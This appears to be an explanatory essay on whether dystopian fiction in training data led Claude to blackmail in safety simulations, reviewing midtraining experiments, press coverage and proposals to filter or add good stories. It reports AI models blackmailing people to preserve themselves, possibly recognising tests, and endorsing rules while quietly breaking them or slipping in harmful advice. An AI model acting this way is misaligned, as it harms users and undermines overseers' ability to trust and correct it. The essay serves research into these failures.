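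Training on conversations also reduced misbehaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests, the average rate of misbehaviour over three simulations fell only from 22 per cent to 15. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice almost eliminated the misbehaviour. Stories may help for the same reason, since a narrator can explain why a character does the right thing.

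### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Journalists put the conclusion more strongly. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic's statement gave grounds for the headline, but its technical post says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. The company's shorter account for the public, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the behaviour to the pretrained model and the gap in safety training. It recommends good stories but does not say that bad ones caused the behaviour.

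The headline is right only if the blackmail came from pretraining, specifically from text about AI, and within that text from fiction. Anthropic has reasonable evidence that it came from pretraining. Its researchers ran a reduced version of their post-training and found that misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that post-training was failing to remove the behaviour rather than creating it. Training on stories about good AI improved behaviour, which gives some support to the idea that text about AI matters. The post reports no direct test of whether fiction in particular was the source.

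Good stories could improve a model's behavior even if stories about dangerous AI hadn't taught it to blackmail. It could have learned that from Bostrom's arguments, or from crime novels in which people with secrets give in to threats. It could also have worked out the plan from its instructions, which included a goal, a threat to that goal and a man with a secret.

The Next Web (2026) also describes the remedy as a dataset in which fictional AI characters are cornered in the same kind of scenario and choose differently. This combines two sets of training material. The scenarios resembling the test were in Anthropic's examples of an AI declining to misbehave, not in the stories.

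The distinction affects how to read Anthropic's success. The company says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios very like the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The later models did not have that training, so their zeros are more impressive, but stories were only one of many improvements to those models.

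A proper test would train models on four versions of the pretraining text: the complete text, one without fiction about AI, one without non-fiction about AI, and one without either. Researchers would have to replace whatever they removed with the same amount of other text, and decide whether a film review counts as fiction. Tice and colleagues estimate a cost of $35,000 for each of their models. At that price, four models would cost $140,000, and training each one three times to allow for chance would cost $420,000. Models of that size are too weak for the blackmail simulation, but they could answer the two-choice questions.

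*Generative AI & Fictionality (2026)* compares two versions of BERT, an older language model, one trained only on Wikipedia and the other also trained on novels. It finds that BERT learned about characters in particular from the novels. This makes it plausible that fiction shapes what a model learns about how AI characters behave. But the study measures how well BERT predicts missing words, which is very different from measuring what an assistant does with somebody's email.

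### Larger models and harder tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI repeated part of the work of Tice and colleagues on a larger model, similar to its own o4-mini. Researchers gave one copy of the pretrained model 340 million tokens of the good documents, another the same amount of the bad ones, and a third neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the effect of the documents.

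On the original two-choice questions, the copies scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The order stopped holding as the tests became less like the documents. On five of seven conversational tests, the copy given good documents and the copy given bad ones scored about the same. In tasks where the model acted on its own, no two of the three copies differed significantly on average.

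Blackmail was one of the two exceptions, and it is the most interesting result for the claim about science fiction. The copy given good documents behaved better than the copy given bad ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But both behaved better than the copy given neither, so hundreds of millions of tokens about treacherous machines had apparently made this model less inclined to blackmail.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind draw a model's attention to the question of good and bad behaviour, which may help it learn the right lesson later. But the documents may instead have helped the model recognise when it was being tested, which OpenAI did not check. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

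Anthropic reports more lasting benefits than OpenAI. It found that the effect of its documents about Claude's constitution survived further training by trial and error. However, that further training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Anthropic's documents also described Claude by name, while OpenAI used other people's documents about various AI systems.

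Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found another reason for results to differ. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about an imaginary trading world in which dispatchers choose crews according to a charter of fair principles. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest, so the choices were consistent with either following the charter or minimising cost. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

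The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, so that the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, but it explained and endorsed the charter in conversation as readily as before. In a related experiment, a different model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheap crew anyway.

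Good stories may not be enough to keep a model honest, because a few careless examples in post-training could undo their effect without changing how the model talks. Tice and colleagues found a similar weakness. All their models, including the ones given good examples, began to behave badly across many subjects after training on dangerous medical or financial advice. But models that Baines and colleagues had first trained to maximise profit also changed course after a few contrary examples. So if dystopian fiction such as *The Terminator* has given a model bad expectations, good post-training may not need much material to correct them.

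### Human characters

Stories can affect a model even when they contain no AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until the other person is insulting, then slips in something harmful while staying friendly. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave it in 0.9 per cent of the conversations with insults.

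The model also picked up preferences that no character stated. In some stories, a helper gave excellent advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator described the helper's fingers hesitating over the keys. A model trained on such stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

The researchers then tested which characters had the most influence. In one set of stories, helpful people started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people talked about crows. The assistant trained on these stories tended to talk about bees. When the researchers instructed it to play an unhelpful character, it leaned towards talking about crows instead.

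If AI characters in pretraining work the same way, which these experiments don't establish, the most frightening machines may not have the most influence. An assistant is much less like the Terminator, or Colossus commanding the world, than like HAL before the killings, who is polite, knowledgeable and eager to help, or the humanoid that cooks dinner and then hides the knives. Developers who wanted to offset the effect of fiction would then need stories about caring machines that accept a refusal, as well as stories about nonviolent machines.

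### Filters and bedtime stories

Ed Finn, who writes the newsletter Imagination Everywhere, responded to Anthropic's work in November 2026 with *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*. He argues that people have given their models a poor "imagination diet" of thousands of frightening tales about AI. He calls this a failure of parenting, since parents tell small children stories about bravery and kindness, while developers have trained their models on humanity's worst fears. He concludes that models need stories about robots behaving well, and that removing bad examples isn't enough.

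The experiments support Finn's recommendation better than his diagnosis. He treats it as predictable that Claude acts like the fictional machines in its training data, and so takes as settled what Anthropic called "most likely". His comparison with children also needs some adjustment, because good bedtime stories are full of wolves and witches. Similarly, many of the good documents that Tice and colleagues used describe an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it. A model trained only on stories about cheerful robots might not recognise a temptation to act wrongly.

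That is also a reason to doubt proposals to filter out text about dangerous AI. Filtering helped the small model, but after post-training the benefit shrank to 6 percentage points, from 34 per cent to 28. For a model that already had good examples, the benefit was only 2 points, from 9 per cent to 7. Filtering also removes almost a tenth of the training text, most of which is unrelated to dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues would keep filters for narrower material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being monitored.

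Filtering science fiction out of the training data would also leave in the facts a model needs to attempt blackmail in the test. A model trained without stories about HAL would still learn from newspapers that people will pay to hide an affair, and from almost any story about a job that somebody who has lost it can't finish the work.
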